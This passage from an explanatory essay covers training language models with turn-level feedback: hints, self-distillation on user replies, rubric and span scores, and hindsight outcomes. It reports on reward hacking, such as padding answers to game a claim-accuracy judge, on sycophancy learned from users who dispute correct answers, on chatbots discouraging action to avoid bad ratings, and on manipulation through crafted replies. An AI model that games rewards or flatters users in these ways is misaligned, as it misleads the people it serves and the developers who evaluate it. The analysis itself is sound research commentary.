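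In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, which produces an error message but barely affects the final reward. The hint for that turn lists the available tools.

| | Student, without the hint | Teacher, with the hint | Push on the student's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that doesn't exist | 70% | 2% | −0.97 |
| Suitable tool | 20% | 85% | +0.72 |
| Another real tool | 10% | 13% | +0.24 |

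The last column assumes the usual form of the loss, KL(student ‖ teacher). If p is the student's probability for a tool and q is the teacher's, the push is

p × [log(q/p) + KL(student ‖ teacher)].

A whole-response update might do the opposite. If the attempt succeeds despite the error, with R − b = 0.4, the update reinforces every call in it and raises the logit of the missing tool by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Over many attempts, the bad call would become rarer if it hurt the final result. But if it lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point, the average update lowers the tool's logit by just 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.005, or about 0.001.

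Cursor applied the method to many kinds of behaviour, from coding style to communication. Composer 2.5's overall improvement doesn't show how much the hints contributed, because the model also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and Cursor's announcement doesn't compare versions trained with and without the hints. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) similarly combines turn-level written feedback with reinforcement learning, and reports that this can improve behaviour that is hard to train with a final reward alone, without disturbing the rest of the training.

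The missing tool is an easy case because the error message shows which turn was wrong and the list of real tools is certain to be correct. A confusing explanation triggers no error, so a person or another model has to find it and describe a better one. A thumbs-down on the finished task doesn't show where the explanation was or how to improve it.

### Why written feedback helps

An earlier paper measured a similar method on its own. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the feedback is text such as an error message or the result of a failed test. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It computes the probability of each token in the original attempt again, with the feedback in view, and each token gets the score

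log [probability with the feedback / probability without it].

In one example, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The scores were close to zero for most of the code and strongly negative where the code set the end of the range.

The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for a group of attempts at the same task, and applies the result equally to every token in the attempt. On 131 programming problems, GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.9% to 41.2%, while self-distillation raised it to 48.8%. Self-distillation also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It adds little computing time because calculating probabilities for existing text is much faster than generating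 new text.

Self-distillation uses feedback that contains more information than GRPO's, and applies it more precisely. To separate these effects, the researchers averaged each attempt's token scores into one number. This version still clearly beat GRPO but did worse than the full method, so part of the benefit comes from the information in the error message and part from applying it to the right tokens. A thumbs-down without an explanation contains much less information and gives the teacher little help in locating the fault.

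The model also has to be good at using feedback. Small models improved only slightly over GRPO, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than with GRPO. The teacher can also deteriorate, because it shares the student's weights. When the researchers let it change freely, training eventually broke down and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 50.6% when they kept the teacher close to its initial state.

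*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to give the better answer on the first attempt. Hübotter and colleagues tried a basic version of this by training the model to imitate its own successful revisions. This reached 42.7%, slightly above GRPO, but it needed twice as many generated answers as self-distillation, and the model lost more of its other abilities.

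A teacher with more information isn't always better. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher either a correct solution or a critique of each step in the student's own reasoning. Training with the critique scored 5.27 percentage points higher than training with the solution, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A correct solution differs from the student's attempt in wording and approach almost everywhere, so a teacher given one also pushes the student to change steps that were right.

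The same problem can occur when training agents. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that showing the teacher a complete successful demonstration at every turn left the agent worse than before training. When the teacher instead saw short notes on what had gone wrong at each turn, the method matched GRPO on two benchmarks using one eighth as many attempts.

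Other methods restrict the update to part of the response. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) has a model quote the first wrong sentence in an answer and leaves everything before it out of the update. If the quote doesn't match the answer, the method uses the whole response. *HINT-SD* (2026) reviews the complete attempt to choose which turns to correct. If either method picks the wrong step, training changes something that worked and may leave the real mistake uncorrected.

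### Scores for spans, steps and criteria

An older approach has people score parts of a response instead of the whole. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the faulty passages in long answers and say what was wrong with them. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The relevance model scored parts of sentences, the accuracy model scored sentences, and the completeness model scored the full answer. During training, each part's reward arrived at the end of that part:

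reward for a part = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

The resulting model made fewer errors than one trained on preferences between whole answers. But the relevance score favoured short answers and the completeness score favoured long ones, so the researchers still had to choose how much weight to give each.

More recently, developers have had a language model score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*). The scores show what was good about a response, but not necessarily which part was good. If the developer adds up the scores and applies the total to every token, training still rewards or penalizes the response as a whole.

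Adding up the scores can also hide a serious fault. Suppose accuracy counts for 0.4 of the total, and completeness, tone and layout for 0.2 each. A wrong answer with full marks on everything else scores 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 given to a correct answer that fails on everything else. A developer can prevent this by counting the other criteria only when the answer is accurate. Han and colleagues similarly suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

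The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the criteria used to train Cursor's previous commercial model. The main reward depended on the quality of the finished code and applied to every token the model wrote during the attempt, including its summaries of earlier work. Other rewards covered coding style and communication, and penalties covered bad habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

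These extra rewards can have too much influence if a developer rescales the rewards in each group of attempts by dividing by their standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, and one scores 0.01 higher for style. After rescaling, that attempt's advantage is 2.6, the same as if it had been the only correct attempt. Cursor leaves out this rescaling because it exaggerates small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

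Cursor's list of criteria also turned out to be incomplete. During training, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using no tools except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and adds new rewards when necessary.

People can supply criteria as well as scores. For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues had annotators answer specific questions about a response and rewrite poor ones. The questions changed as new faults appeared, but annotators were always asked whether the character had refused without good reason and whether it was repeating a stock pattern. A developer can learn much more from these answers than from a thumbs-down, but unlike user ratings, they aren't free, because they require trained annotators.

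Users might help by pointing to a faulty step. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* tested this with 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems. Simulated users made comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" but didn't give the right answer. A small Llama model revised the solutions and learned to prefer the revisions. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the comments came from existing human labels for each step, and a real student who could reliably find the wrong step might not need the chatbot's help. The paper also reports no results for a model trained on revisions made without the comments, so the gain may not depend on knowing where the error was.

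Finer scores don't always improve training. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents in eight simulated environments and found that scoring a conversation as a whole worked better than giving its turns different scores. One possible reason is that a turn's value can depend on what follows, as with a clarifying question that looks useless until the user answers it.

### Learning from the user's next message

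A user's reply often contains the explanation that a thumbs-down lacks, and it doesn't require a rating button. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again with feedback, such as a correction or an added requirement. By comparison, Google's developers rated 0.6% of turns.

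The researchers had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite its earlier responses in light of these user replies, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. The model also received a summary of the user's preferences from past conversations. An AI judge compared the model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards.

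The user's feedback accounted for at most about 6 points of that 19.5-point gain. When the model wrote its new responses without seeing the reply or its first attempt, the win rate still reached 46.3%. Feedback made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, where the model scored 35.2% with it and 34.7% without it.

The method also depended heavily on a conventional reward model to discard bad examples. This filtering raised the gain on the test with WildChat users from 2.5 points to 23.4. The researchers describe the raw conversations as noisy, with harmful feedback and replies that contradict earlier requests. Filtering makes the data usable, but it brings back a model that scores whole responses, and any mistakes in its scores.

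Kleine Buening and colleagues apply self-distillation to conversations, which avoids both the rewrite and the reward model. The teacher is the same model with the user's next message added to the prompt. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains that the answer should have been only YES or NO. With the complaint in its prompt, the teacher gives the words after "YES" a lower probability, so training discourages those words but not "YES".

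The researchers trained several models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. One set came from a curated collection rich in feedback, and the other was a random sample. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
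| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the data needed no labels, and its responses came from older ChatGPT models. Training a smaller model to imitate those responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the useful information must have come from the users' replies. Irrelevant replies did little harm in the examples the researchers examined. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the scores for the email's words were close to zero.

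Conversations where the user never replies are still a problem. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 curated conversations had no second message from the user, so they contributed nothing, whether the user was satisfied or had given up.

The method can also adapt quickly to one person. With simulated users who wanted short, casual answers, a model trained on 50 exchanges beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the user's preference, the model soon adapted to the new one. This speed is useful for a personal assistant but risky for a model that everyone shares, because attackers can write replies too. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

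Even a sincere reply may apply only to the person who wrote it, as when someone complains that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) gives both the teacher and the student a regularly updated list of guesses about the user's preferences, but gives only the teacher the user's next message. If the list includes a guess that the user is vegan, the student can learn to suggest vegan recipes to such users instead of to everyone. The approach requires a record of each user, and a wrong guess could affect many later answers.

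Edits can locate a fault even more precisely than replies. Suppose a user accepts a 50-line program and changes line 31. A developer could treat the edited program as the preferred response and train on the pair with DPO, which compares how much training has changed the probability of each version. The first 30 lines are the same in both versions, so their terms cancel and don't affect the update. The terms for the lines after the change don't fully cancel, because each token's probability depends on the text before it.

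The edit doesn't show why the user made it, though. It may have fixed a bug or only renamed a variable to suit the user's taste. Users also leave in bugs they don't notice. Cursor already uses the survival of edits as one signal in its live training loop, and says that training on such implied feedback is noisy and needs large batches to make progress.

### Waiting for the outcome

Replies and edits usually arrive within minutes, before a user knows whether a purchase or a piece of advice worked out. Liang and colleagues tried to train on later judgements without making people live through the consequences. They used a large language model to simulate a user who talked to a chatbot and decided what to buy. The model then simulated the outcome and compared two such encounters in light of their results. They collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train chatbots for each of three settings: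 shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice.

In the shopping setting, training on immediate judgements raised simulated customers' satisfaction, but their true benefit fell below zero. When the judgements were made after the outcome, both rose. In the earlier comparison of ratings, real shoppers also did better with the chatbot trained on these later judgements.

The method works because the chatbot's claims can't change the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. Inaccurate outcomes could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice.

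The benefits partly carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgements and 0.50 after training on hindsight. On a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the corresponding scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667. Training on hindsight about purchases therefore did little to stop a chatbot from agreeing with users' opinions.

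Even in hindsight, users also don't learn about the options they didn't choose. Real shoppers who bought nothing, for example, received no new information before their second rating. A chatbot trained on such feedback could avoid bad ratings by discouraging people from acting, as the one in the booking experiment did. This doesn't seem to have happened in the shop, where customers' average benefit was well above zero, which is the value of buying nothing.

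The main difficulty is finding out what happened. The shop had a table of every product's features, so the simulation could use the correct answer. No such table exists for whether someone should leave a job or apologise to a friend, and Liang and colleagues accept that long, complicated chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. A company could wait for real outcomes instead, but the feedback would describe an old model. At Cursor's rate of up to one version every five hours, a judgement collected after 30 days would concern a model up to 144 versions out of date. Many other things also affect how a month turns out, so detecting the effect of one conversation would take more answers.

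### When precise feedback is wrong

More precise feedback can train a model more precisely towards the wrong goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, learning from a user's replies is equivalent to maximising that user's own hidden reward. This is good if the user wants accurate answers, but it also means that training will favour agreement if that is what the user wants.

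Suppose a chatbot answers "Great question! It's Canberra." and the user, who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, replies "No, it's Sydney." Given that reply, the model might lower its probability for "Canberra" from 97% to 60%. The score for that word would be log(0.60 / 0.97) = −0.48, while the score for the compliment would stay near zero. Self-distillation would have identified the part the user objected to, but that was the only part that was right. A model that keeps its correct answers when users dispute them would make a better teacher, but many models don't do so reliably.

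Asking users to score separate criteria has a similar weakness. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often called the chatbot that took their side in a quarrel "objective" or "fair". If asked to rate fairness separately from friendliness, many would probably give that chatbot high marks for both.

Separate scores still help a developer who knows what to look for. In the earlier example where users could barely check the facts, separate scores could show that users were mostly rewarding flattery, and the developer could then remove that reward. But the share of correct responses would still rise only to 55%, because users would know no more about the facts than before.

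The developer could get that knowledge from experts, tests or an AI judge that looks things up. But a judge that scores each part is another proxy, and training can exploit both its mistakes about individual parts and the way it divides a response. Suppose the judge rewards the share of claims that are accurate. An answer with four difficult claims, three of them correct, scores 75%. Adding twelve obvious facts raises the score to 15 out of 16, or 94%, although the wrong claim remains and is harder to find. Rewarding the number of correct claims would encourage even more padding. A separate score for relevance could discourage it, but only while the relevance judge can recognise padding in the forms that training produces.
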